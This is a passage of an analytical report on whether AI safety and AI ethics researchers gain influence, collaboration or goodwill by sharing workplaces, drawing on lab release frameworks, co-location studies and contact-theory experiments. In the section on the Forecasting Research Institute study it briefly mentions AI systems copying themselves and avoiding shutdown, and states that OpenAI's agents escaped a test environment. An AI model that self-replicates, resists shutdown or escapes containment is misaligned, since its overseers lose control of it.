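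Employers can still stop a release over social harms by other routes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of its framework as a complement to Google's existing responsibility practices. Those practices included review by the ethics team RESIN, which could block releases until Google split it up. None of the employers in the table is known to have held back a general-purpose model because of discrimination.

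The law may provide another way to block a model's release. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code, discriminatory profiling could keep a model off the market, but only if the company first decided that the risk was systemic. OpenAI says its original framework is still the basis for handling the most serious risks.

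### How much power the safety frameworks give safety staff

Even with a threshold for weapons risks, OpenAI's leadership can reject its weapons testers' advice. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic has also loosened its commitments. It used to promise to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unless others do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

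That reasoning may be correct, but it weakens a safety researcher's position inside the company. The researcher could point to a promise under the old wording, whereas a manager can now reply that rivals are going ahead anyway. Outside checks may compensate a little. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers.

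Safety staff probably have the least power over models that a company uses only internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that much less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and cites researchers who suspect that companies may have hardly any formal process for internal use. This matters more to safety researchers than to most ethics researchers, because a model that helps to build its successor could do serious damage before any customer sees it.

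Written rules also reveal little about whether managers listen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on risk culture, which includes how far they build attention to risk into everyday work. Eight companies, including Google DeepMind, scored 10 per cent or less, and Anthropic scored 50 per cent. The scores are for documents, so a company with a poor score might still treat its safety staff well.

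### Whether safety staff have higher status

The strongest evidence that employers favor safety over ethics is that three leading AI companies' frameworks include procedures for dangers that safety researchers study but none for discrimination. OpenAI also promised computing power to a safety team, and it filled its top safety post immediately but left its ethicist's post empty.

The evidence about people is much more mixed. Safety formally ranked above ethics, but this gave OpenAI's safety researchers little protection. The company refused their requests for chips and closed their team, and three of them lost their jobs.

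Reporting lines don't clearly favour safety staff either. Some members of Google's responsibility unit resisted its transfer to global affairs, but Anthropic also described its Frontier Red Team as part of its Policy organisation in a job advertisement. If working under policy staff is a sign of low status, then some of Anthropic's best-known safety researchers had low status too. The arrangement may instead have helped them reach people in government.

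Freedom to speak seems to vary more between companies than between the two communities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said publicly that he thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that he stayed in his job. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team describes similar freedom, but OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over what they had allegedly told outsiders. Stating an opinion is different from sharing internal material, though, so Hubinger's case does not show how Anthropic would have treated the OpenAI researchers.

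When companies restrict what their researchers publish, outside researchers lose a lot, because they rely heavily on company work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 papers on generative AI from companies and 3,578 from universities. The company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the university papers.

On the available evidence, safety ranks above ethics in the rules for releasing models, at least at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There is no good evidence that safety researchers are paid better, and too little evidence to say whether they get more computing power after product teams take their share. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone objected, which would be more informative to outsiders than a count of cancelled launches. If a company published this number separately for objections about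 weapons and about discrimination, outsiders could see whose objections its managers act on, although they would still have to allow for how much each change cost.

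## Whether sharing a workplace changes who is hired and what is studied

Scientists in other fields have been assigned to shared offices almost at random, but AI safety and AI ethics researchers have not. Studies of those scientists give good reason to expect neighbours to collaborate more, and some reason to expect their research to become more alike. None of these studies measured whom the neighbours later hired.

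### Laboratories moved around a Paris campus

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses laboratory moves at the Jussieu science campus in Paris to study how proximity affects research. France banned asbestos from public buildings in 1996, and over the next 17 years a separate agency cleared the campus section by section. It moved laboratories in five waves, often at short notice and with little regard for which neighbours the researchers wanted.

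The study is valuable because the labs did not choose their neighbours. Before the moves, labs in the same building were already 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as labs in different buildings, but they may have been neighbours because they wanted to work together. Catalini followed 383 pairs of labs that came to share a building because of the asbestos, and compared each pair's publications before and after. Sharing a building increased the likelihood of a joint paper 3.5 times. Joint papers were rare to begin with, as only 0.4 per cent of all lab pairs wrote together in an average year, and the increase took at least two years to appear.

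Catalini also measured the direction of research by comparing the references that each lab cited in papers it wrote without the other. After two labs had been neighbours for five years or more, their references were 20 per cent more similar. When the moves separated labs, their references became less similar, but they did not write significantly fewer papers together. If Google's researchers behave the same way, those the company moved to global affairs in September 2026 will keep writing papers with former colleagues in DeepMind, while the two groups' topics slowly diverge.

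The estimated increase in joint papers was 1.8 percentage points for labs that had worked on different topics and 0.6 for labs that had worked on similar ones. That difference would be encouraging for safety and ethics researchers if it were real, but both estimates are so imprecise that it could easily be chance.

Labs also shifted some collaboration from other partners to their new neighbours. While labs were away from their original buildings, the share of their campus collaboration that involved neighbouring labs rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the share with labs elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. An employer that seats its alignment team beside its fairness team might likewise gain joint papers between the two teams but lose some that either would have written with a third team.

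### Ninety minutes in the same room

In 2012, Harvard Medical School offered $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging and required anyone who wanted to apply to attend one of three evening events. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly divided about 400 researchers among 12 rooms, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of one another's ideas. Pairs in the same room were 75 per cent more likely to later apply for a grant together (0.28 per cent did, compared with 0.16 per cent of pairs in different rooms).

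That percentage is based on very few people. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The evening mostly helped pairs who already worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. They made up 11 of the 19, and the evening had no detectable effect on pairs from different areas.

The experiment did not measure what participants studied afterwards, but *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed their publications for six years and used data from electronic badges that had recorded who talked to whom. Pairs with a moderate overlap in interests picked up about twice as many of each other's research keywords if they had talked. Talking made little difference to pairs with very few or very many shared interests. Over the six years, pairs with some common interests wrote more papers together, while pairs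 from the same field wrote fewer and cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors.

If this pattern holds for AI researchers, the best candidates for a joint project are people whose subjects partly overlap, such as a specialist in reward modelling and an ethicist who studies whose values a model should follow. A meeting between a specialist in adversarial attacks and a scholar of welfare policy would probably produce little. The follow-up used the same participants as the original experiment, so it does not independently confirm the original experiment's findings.

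### Neighbours in different departments

The closest thing to a replication of the Paris study comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where administrators relocated staff between 2005 and 2015 because of renovations and new buildings. Salazar Miranda and Claudel (2021), in *Spatial proximity matters*, found that researchers who moved into the same building wrote 1.85 more papers a year per hundred pairs five years later. Some pairs may have started working together before the move, because the number had already risen that year and papers take about a year to get from submission to publication. The effect was larger for people in the same field than for people in unrelated ones, which is closer to the Harvard result than to the Paris one. The study did not look at research topics.

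Safety and ethics teams usually have different managers even within the same organization, which may matter as much as how close they sit. Reif, Lecuona Torras and Cummings (2026), in *Space and Structure*, studied a company that moved its headquarters and mixed its departments more or less at random in the new seating plan. Sitting close together increased contact mainly between people in the same department. Sitting near a supervisor reduced contact with other departments, possibly because people wanted to be seen doing their own department's work.

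The online supplement to *Space and structure* reports that, among 108 employees, the frequency of contact with people in other departments rose only from 2.19 to 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the number of these contacts did not change significantly. Yet in a survey three months after the move, employees tended to agree that they now collaborated with people in other areas they had not worked with before. These results can both be true because employees had kept only 62 per cent of their old contacts in other departments and replaced the rest. When members of an AI company's ethics team say they have begun working with safety colleagues, as Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has, they too may have replaced old contacts rather than added to them.

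Small distances seem to matter within a company. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) found that software engineers at a large American firm received 18.3 per cent more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. They also found that a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states away. These engineers belonged to the same team and met every day, so researchers in separate teams may be even less likely to make the walk.

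Distance between employers may matter less than it used to. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, analysed 1.6 million preprints and found that the distance between two institutions influenced whether their researchers wrote together less and less from 2021 to 2023. A safety researcher can now find an ethicist at another institution more easily than a Paris chemist could find a distant physicist in 1999, so a shared workplace may add less than it did then. Video calls are least effective at replacing meetings between strangers. When MIT closed its campus during the pandemic, people formed fewer new loose connections by email, according to *The effect of co-location on human communication networks* (2022).

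*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) found that professors who changed university worked with more new people afterwards, but the novelty of their research hardly changed. Novelty is different from subject matter, though, since a professor could switch from robustness to fairness without becoming any more original.

All of these studies also differ from the AI cases in important ways. The Paris labs had no reason to think that their new neighbours' whole field was a distraction or concerned with imaginary dangers. The labs could also choose their own topics, whereas a company researcher's manager may not let them take up a neighbour's question.

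### What staff data exist

There is little public information about who works on these teams. The EU AI Office's figures separate its safety unit from the rest of its staff, The Verge's profile of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team describes several members' training, and Cambridge's staff page lists each person's centre. None of these sources breaks the teams down by gender or nationality. Names are an unreliable guide to gender, because many are used by both men and women, and an even worse guide to nationality.

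Diversity figures for a whole company or ministry would not reveal a change in who a small team hires. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made up less than half a per cent of the company in 2025, so it could have gone from all men to all women without visibly changing the company-wide figures.

Comparisons over time can also mislead, because a reorganisation can change a team's make-up without anyone new being hired. If a safety team of 20 people, four of them women, absorbs an ethics team of 10, six of them women, the safety team's share of women rises from 20% to 33%.

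| Group | Women | All staff | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team before the merger | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Ethics team before the merger | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Both teams together before the merger | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Merged team | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Merged team after three women resign | 7 | 27 | 26% |

After the merger, the safety director could report that the share of women had risen from 20 per cent in the old safety team to 33 per cent in the new department, although the employer had hired nobody. If three women then resigned, the share would be 26 per cent, still higher than in the old safety team, even though the employer had lost almost a third of the women in this work. A fair comparison is between the new department and both teams combined before the merger.

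A workplace can also bring in new disciplines by moving existing staff. When Google moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024, DeepMind gained ethics researchers without Google recruiting any. The Anthropic Institute began with three existing teams, so most of the variety in its staff came from people Anthropic already employed.

Recruitment is a better place to look for an effect. If two of the last ten people hired for safety posts before the merger were women, and four of the first ten hired afterwards were, hiring would have changed, but with so few people the change could easily be due to chance. To tell whether the merger had an effect, an outsider would need several years of appointments, sorted by type of post, and the same figures for a safety team that had not merged.

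A few job advertisements from Anthropic and the UK institute suggest that societal teams may be recruiting more for engineering skills. A safety team that began recruiting social scientists after working beside them would be better evidence that the shared workplace mattered, but no clear example has come to light at these employers. DeepMind hired two philosophers in 2026, but both already had ties to the safety and ethics communities.

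### Which topics and methods crossed over

Readers can apply the same rule to every employer's research agenda by asking whether a topic, method or staff member moved between the safety and ethics communities, and whether the move lasted.

| Employer | What crossed | Direction | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation of users, as a threshold for severe risk | Ethics to safety | Yes, still in the rules in 2026 |
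| Anthropic | Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude | Societal research to safety monitoring | Yes, in wide use a year later |
| Anthropic | Human control of AI agents, studied by observing users | Safety to societal research | Too recent to tell |
| Anthropic | Alex Tamkin, who joined the alignment team | Societal research to safety | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Searching for the strongest effect a model can have, applied to political persuasion | Safety to social science | The team was still publishing in June 2026 |
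| EU AI Office | Discrimination, as a main systemic risk in the draft Code | Ethics to safety | No, off the main list by the third draft |
| University of Cambridge | Nothing clear since the centres joined one institute | — | — |
| NIST | Nothing documented | — | — |
| Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI | No known crossing; the ethics staff who were moved mostly went to product teams | — | — |

A document can list both communities' subjects without either community taking up the other's. The first draft of the EU Code listed discrimination next to cyberattacks, but a company could have given each to a different team and combined the two reports. Most of the Anthropic Institute's agenda could be divided in the same way.

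A merged question is one that neither team could answer well alone. One example is whether people supervise an AI agent less closely as they get used to it. To answer it, researchers need to observe users, which is social science, and to know which actions would be dangerous without supervision, which is a safety problem. The UK persuasion experiment is another example, because its design drew on both fields.

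The topics and methods that lasted all deal with how AI systems and their users interact. Both communities already had reasons to care about that, which fits the finding at Harvard that ideas spread best between people with some shared interests. Discrimination has fared much worse as a topic, both in the EU Code and at the UK institute. Sharing a workplace may help the two communities pursue the concerns they have in common without leading either to adopt the other's distinct concerns.

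### Other reasons for the agendas to converge

The same topics might have crossed between the two fields without shared workplaces. Millions of people began talking to chatbots after 2022, and some came to depend on them emotionally. Google's responsibility unit, Anthropic and the UK institute all took up the psychological effects of chatbots, although they organize their teams differently. The spread of chatbots is a simpler explanation for this than three separate effects of sharing a workplace. Similarly, once companies were selling AI agents to the public, safety researchers could study human control by observing customers instead of imagining future systems.

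Politics can make agendas look alike by removing their differences, as it did at the UK institute and NIST. The remaining work was mostly on security and measurement, which both communities could do. Funding can have the same effect, since researchers who depend on project grants tend to describe their work in the terms funders use that year.

One way to separate these causes is to compare mixed employers with employers that have only one of the communities. Suppose that between 2022 and 2026 the share of safety researchers who study manipulation or emotional dependence rises from 10 to 30 per cent at mixed employers, and from 10 to 25 per cent at employers without ethics staff. Sharing a workplace could then account for at most five of the 20 percentage points gained at mixed employers, and some of those five might come from selection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers in general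 have come to resemble ethics papers, which is consistent with a trend that doesn't depend on sharing a workplace.

In Paris, neighbours took at least two years to start writing more papers together or citing more of the same work. The UK institute's persuasion experiments began in December 2024, less than a year after it appointed Chris Summerfield to lead its societal research. That is fast for an idea that grew out of conversations between neighbours, and the experiments look more like a project the institute had hired people to do. The Anthropic Institute published its agenda two months after opening, so the agenda mostly reflects what its teams were already doing. If the Paris timetable applies, any effect of the Institute on what its researchers study should start to show in about 2028.

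## Whether working together reduces hostility

Researchers can share a building, and even write a paper together, and still think each other's field is a waste of money. Psychologists have long studied whether contact improves such attitudes, mostly between ethnic, religious and other social groups. Their better experiments suggest that it usually helps a little, mainly with attitudes towards the people someone has met. None of those experiments involved AI safety and AI ethics researchers, so the results may not apply to them.

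### Allport's four conditions

The psychologist Gordon Allport set out contact theory in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), after studies suggested that desegregated housing and workplaces had made white Americans less prejudiced. Allport did not think that meeting people was enough. If contact stayed casual, he warned, "the more contact the more trouble", a line that Paluck, Green and Green (2019) quote in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*. His student Thomas Pettigrew later listed four conditions for contact to work:

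- Equal status: neither group ranks above the other in the shared situation.
- Common goals: both groups want the same result.
- Cooperation: they work together to get it.
- Support from authority: the law, custom or the people in charge back the contact.

Teams can share a goal without cooperating. An alignment team and a fairness team may both want a model to be safe at launch, yet test it separately and send their manager two reports.

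Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, tested the three most studied explanations: contact increases knowledge of the other group, lowers anxiety about meeting its members, and makes it easier to empathize with them and see their point of view. At an AI company, an ethics researcher might learn that an alignment specialist also worries about biased hiring software. The specialist, who had expected to be accused of spreading hype for technology executives, might relax after a few ordinary lunches together. Helping a colleague answer complaints from people harmed by a model might build empathy. But knowledge can also increase hostility, for instance if the specialist learns that the ethicist does think his life's work addresses an imaginary problem.

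### Stricter studies find smaller effects

The best-known evidence for the theory is Pettigrew and Tropp's *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006), which combined 713 samples from 515 studies. Prejudice was lower where there was more contact, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, were 20 points on a 100-point scale of warmth, that would be about nine points. The benefit seemed to extend from the people met to their whole group, and it appeared even where Allport's conditions were missing.

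However, 95 per cent of those studies did not assign contact at random. People who already like another group tend to seek out its members, and the same selection effect makes mixed AI workplaces hard to interpret. Paluck and her co-authors therefore included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured attitudes at least a day later, and found 27. The average effect was still large, but bigger experiments had smaller effects, a sign that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Three of the experiments had a public analysis plan, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards, and their average effect was close to zero.

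Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) covers 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants and counts only the outcomes that the researchers had named beforehand as most important. The newest review, Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026), covers 61 papers on face-to-face contact.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 |
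|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 studies, mostly not randomised | 0.43 | 8.6 |
| Paluck and colleagues, 2019 | Randomised experiments | 0.39 | 7.8 |
| Paluck and colleagues, 2019 | The three with a plan of analysis | 0.016 | 0.3 |
| Clochard, 2026 | Randomised experiments | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| Clochard, 2026 | Registered experiments only | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Lowe, 2025 | Registered experiments, main outcomes only | 0.08 | 1.6 |

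The two newest estimates for registered experiments differ partly because the reviewers chose outcomes differently. On 13 studies that both covered, Lowe's rules gave an average effect of 0.04, while an earlier version of Clochard's review gave 0.12. The effect is therefore probably around a tenth of a standard deviation. This averages over very different programmes, and Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future programmes would make relations slightly worse.

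Allport's conditions have not been good predictors of how well contact reduces hostility. In Lowe's review, face-to-face programmes that met all four did no better than the rest. Clochard found that programmes with stronger common goals had smaller effects, though this may simply be because researchers with weak designs wrote up their results only when they were impressive. Experiments that varied one condition at a time give the conditions more support. In one experiment in Mexico, supporters of rival parties spent ten minutes on a shared task. Some pairs knew that both people's answers would count equally towards the reward, and others knew that only one person's would. Both groups behaved more tolerantly straight afterwards, but the improvement lasted only in the pairs whose answers counted equally.

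The evidence has another gap when applied to AI researchers. None of the experiments Paluck and her co-authors collected tested contact between racial or ethnic groups among people over 25. The participants in Lowe's set were older on average and included more adults, but none of those experiments brought together people from two research fields.

### Teammates, opponents and people on the same assembly line

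Two sports experiments described by Lowe suggest limits to the benefits of contact. In Iraq, Salma Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christian footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, players from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But they were not detectably more likely to go to a mixed social event, visit a restaurant in the mostly Muslim city of Mosul or donate to a mixed charity.

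Lowe (2021) randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams and opponents. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50 per cent more other-caste players for a future match. Playing against other castes seemed to have a negative effect, though the estimate was imprecise. Paying players for their individual performance made teammates compete with one another but did not undo the benefit of being on the same team. Similarly, rivalry for promotion within a mixed team at an AI company may do little damage, whereas two neighbouring teams that bid for the same chips are closer to opponents.

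Studies of people at work are rarer. In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams with Muslims. On assembly-line tasks, which required constant coordination, the mixed teams produced less, but Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims improved. Mixing had neither effect on jobs that people could do mostly alone. If research teams are similar, seating an ethicist near an alignment group will do little to reduce hostility, while having them design a test together will do more, though the work will go slowly at first. A director who judged the merger by its output in the first six months might reverse it just as people were beginning to get on.

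Some of the most intensive contact anyone has tested was in the Norwegian army, where recruits shared rooms through eight weeks of boot camp. They had the same rank, the same tasks and a strong authority over them. Living with ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but didn't make them more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Men who shared rooms with women held more egalitarian views afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

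Farmers and herders in Nigeria are also a useful comparison because they compete for resources, as safety and ethics researchers do. Over 18 months in ten communities, the charity Mercy Corps set up joint committees with $27,000 to spend on projects such as boreholes, held public discussions and provided mediation for local leaders. Compared with people in five communities without the programme, residents reported better relations and felt physically safer. Most of them had not taken part, so the researchers think the programme changed what the community regarded as normal. The programme had too many components to show which one worked, but an AI employer could easily copy the joint budget.

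The sports results fit a wider pattern. Contact improved attitudes or behaviour towards the other group in general by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations less than it improved outcomes that included the people met, in experiments that measured both. Only about a dozen experiments allow that comparison, but if the pattern holds for AI researchers, an alignment specialist at Google DeepMind could come to admire the fairness researchers they work with and still scorn what that field presents at FAccT. Most of the public quarrel is between people who have never worked together, so friendlier offices might hardly affect it.

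Separation may itself do harm. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer training. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice, but men from single-religion classes discriminated more than men who had received no training. Across five experiments, the same comparison found no such harm on average, so the Nigerian result may be unusual. Still, mixed AI workplaces may look friendlier than separate ones partly because working only with one's own community makes people more partisan.

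### Where a theory of prejudice fits this dispute

Contact theory attributes prejudice largely to ignorance, fear and unequal status, which explain only part of the quarrel between the two AI communities. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disagreements into those over definitions, facts, causes and morals. The same categories apply to the dispute between safety and ethics researchers, although they are not the same groups as the podcast's "doomers" and "boomers".

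Contact could settle a disagreement over definitions fairly quickly, because colleagues soon find out what they each mean by "safety". It might also help with disagreements about causes. An ethics researcher who believes that talk of extinction takes money from fairness work could see whether that happens in their own department. Disagreements about facts are harder to settle, because working with someone who worries about a catastrophe doesn't show how likely it is. Contact could clarify moral disagreements without reducing them.

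Contact can reduce dislike without reducing disagreement, and the best evidence comes from experiments on political opponents. Like AI safety and AI ethics researchers, Democrats and Republicans disagree about facts and values, and about what sort of people the other side are. In one experiment, participants either discussed the 2020 election online with a supporter of the other party or wrote an essay about it alone. Three days later, animosity towards the other party was 0.36 standard deviations lower among those who had talked. Six of the seven online experiments in Lowe's review involved political opponents, and online contact had much larger effects than meeting in person. That may be because typing to a stranger is less stressful than meeting one, but participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The results are encouraging for AI researchers, although three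 days is a short time and a hostile colleague is harder to avoid than a stranger online.

The type of conversation also matters. In American experiments, canvassers reduced prejudice against transgender people and immigrants by asking people to imagine the other person's situation. Conversations consisting only of arguments had no effect, according to an earlier draft of Lowe's review (2024). Researchers are trained to exchange arguments, so a seminar on the evidence for existential risk may be a poor way to make them like each other. But asking for empathy can backfire. In a programme for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers, combining mixed classes with lessons in empathy produced the most negative results of any version, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*. The researchers suspect that Lebanese participants felt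 threatened when asked to empathise with people in the same room.

Some hostility also has causes that working together does not remove. Part of the reported anger at NIST over Paul Christiano's appointment was about how officials had hired him, and getting to know him would not have resolved that complaint.

Less hostility could also have a downside. Reimer and Sengupta, in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. Those with more contact with the advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice and were slightly less likely to take collective action against it. The correlations were about −0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, and they have other possible explanations. Still, safety has the higher standing in several companies' rules for releasing models. An ethics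 researcher at such a company who makes friends on the safety team might stop objecting to those rules, and an employer that measured only friendliness would count that as a success.

### Whether to forget who belongs to which field

Psychologists disagree about whether people from different groups should think of each other as group members when they meet. Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued in 1984 that contact works best when people forget group labels and get to know each other as individuals. Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued in 1986 that labels should stay visible, because otherwise people have no reason to connect a pleasant colleague with the colleague's group. They may treat the colleague as an exception and keep their opinion of the rest of the group.

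A mixed evaluation team could follow either approach. If its members know a fairness specialist simply as someone who designs good experiments, they may enjoy working together for years without thinking any better of AI ethics. If the specialist had explained at the start which field the methods came from, and where that field disagrees with theirs, good work would improve their opinion of the field, though keeping labels carries the risk that bad work would damage it. The critical bridging that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend keeps the labels, since authors who practice it say openly where they disagree. Calling the whole team "responsible AI" comes closer to a third approach, in which both groups adopt a larger shared identity.

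Some experimental evidence supports keeping group labels. British football fans showed less hostility to Muslims when researchers had prompted them to see the Liverpool player Mohamed Salah as typical of Muslims. Many recent contact experiments avoid drawing attention to groups so that participants do not guess the purpose. This may be one reason their effects do not spread further.

The number of people someone meets may also matter. In another Indian experiment, Hindus worked for six days either with the same Muslim or with a different one each day. Those with a single partner formed stronger ties, but only those with several partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how they behaved towards Muslims outside the experiment. If the same holds for AI researchers, a safety team would form closer ties with a single embedded ethicist, but rotating several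 through the team would do more to improve its view of ethics research.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI catastrophe

The closest experiment on AI brought together people who were worried about a catastrophe and people who were not. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why.

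Each side had 11 members. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

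Their main task was to look for cruxes, or questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" covered human extinction and a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
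| Gap, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts pointed to events outside the project, saying that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The best shared crux was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

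Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left out an important claim. The worried group had begun its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right.

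The two sides started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group pointed out that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many large mammals when they arrived. The two sides' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at 40 per cent and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.

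The sceptics did not treat the worried group's concern as foolish. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because the label seemed to fit both camps. A third saw no reason for policy to differ between a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die. People who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe may therefore still support the same precautions.

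This is good evidence that intelligent people can spend weeks understanding each other's case without changing their own views. It is much weaker evidence about hostility, because the institute did not measure whether participants liked or respected each other more at the end. The sceptics were also mostly forecasters rather than AI ethics researchers. They doubted that catastrophe was likely, but their careers were not in a field they thought the other side was depriving of funding. The sample was tiny, and the participants had volunteered for a long, civil argument, which people who despise each other would be less likely to do.

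The forecasts are also old by the standards of AI. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. OpenAI's agents have since escaped from a test environment, so the same people might answer differently now. Rosenberg published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), and its subtitle still referred to the "limits of adversarial collaboration".

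For both sides in the study, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This is relevant to contact theory because, if researchers take their cue from their own community, befriending a few people from the other community may matter less than hearing a respected colleague speak well of that group. The institute suggests that future participants meet in person and spend more time together.

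### How the workplaces compare on Allport's conditions

The ratings below are judgements based on public documents. They concern relations between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, so good relations between ethicists and product teams, for example, do not count.

| Workplace | Equal status | Common goals | Cooperation | Support from authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Partly: a council for each kind of risk, but release thresholds cover mainly severe ones | Yes: both tested the Gemini models | Yes: joint papers and evaluations | Mixed: Google moved ethics teams in, then moved a mixed unit out |
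| Anthropic | Partly: societal posts are well paid, but only catastrophic risks have thresholds | Partly: one mission, mostly separate questions | Partly: close work with safeguards staff, less evidence for alignment staff | Yes: leaders expanded the societal team and founded an institute around it |
| OpenAI | No: many safety researchers, one ethicist | Unknown | Unknown | No: it closed safety teams and did not replace the ethicist |
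| Microsoft and Meta | Unknown: no sizeable alignment team is known to have worked beside the ethics teams | Unknown | Unknown | No: both dispersed their ethics teams |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partly: a research director for each side in 2024, but bias later left the remit | Yes: both assess AI for the government | Yes: the persuasion study used both kinds of expertise | Mixed: yes for research on manipulation, no for bias |
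| NIST | Unknown | Partly: both develop measurements | No sign of joint work | Mixed: managers planned a link in 2024, then the government changed the remit |
| EU AI Office | Partly: the law names both concerns, but discrimination has to qualify as systemic | Yes: one law to enforce | Unknown: separate units | Yes: the law requires both tasks |
| University of Cambridge | Mostly: each centre has its own leaders and grants | Partly: one joint programme | Partly: a few joint papers, mostly old | Yes: the university put the centres under one institute |

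DeepMind before the 2026 transfer and the UK institute before the 2025 change of remit come closest to the conditions Allport described. People at each shared a task that needed both safety and ethics knowledge. The Cambridge centres are more equal in status because neither can cut the other's budget, but their researchers can also ignore each other more easily.

Support from authority is the condition that employers have changed most abruptly. Paluck and colleagues counted it as present in 26 of the 27 experiments they reviewed, since researchers usually need permission to run a programme. They found equal status in 17, cooperation in 14 and common goals in 12. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an authority brings two groups together and later withdraws its support, as several AI employers have done.

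Other people could reasonably fill in the table differently. Clochard had the same difficulty rating published experiments, so he also asked outside participants and a language model to rate them. The raters largely agreed, and they judged that no study fully met any of the conditions. Asking staff from each community separately to rate their own workplace would be more informative. If safety researchers thought the two groups had equal status and ethics researchers did not, that difference would be an important result.

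### A study of the next merger or separation

Surveying researchers for several years and finding that those with more contact with the other community became warmer towards it would not be enough to show that contact was the cause. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 31 datasets with 33,348 participants. Contact appeared to improve later attitudes under the usual statistical model, but not under two models that allow more fully for lasting differences between people.

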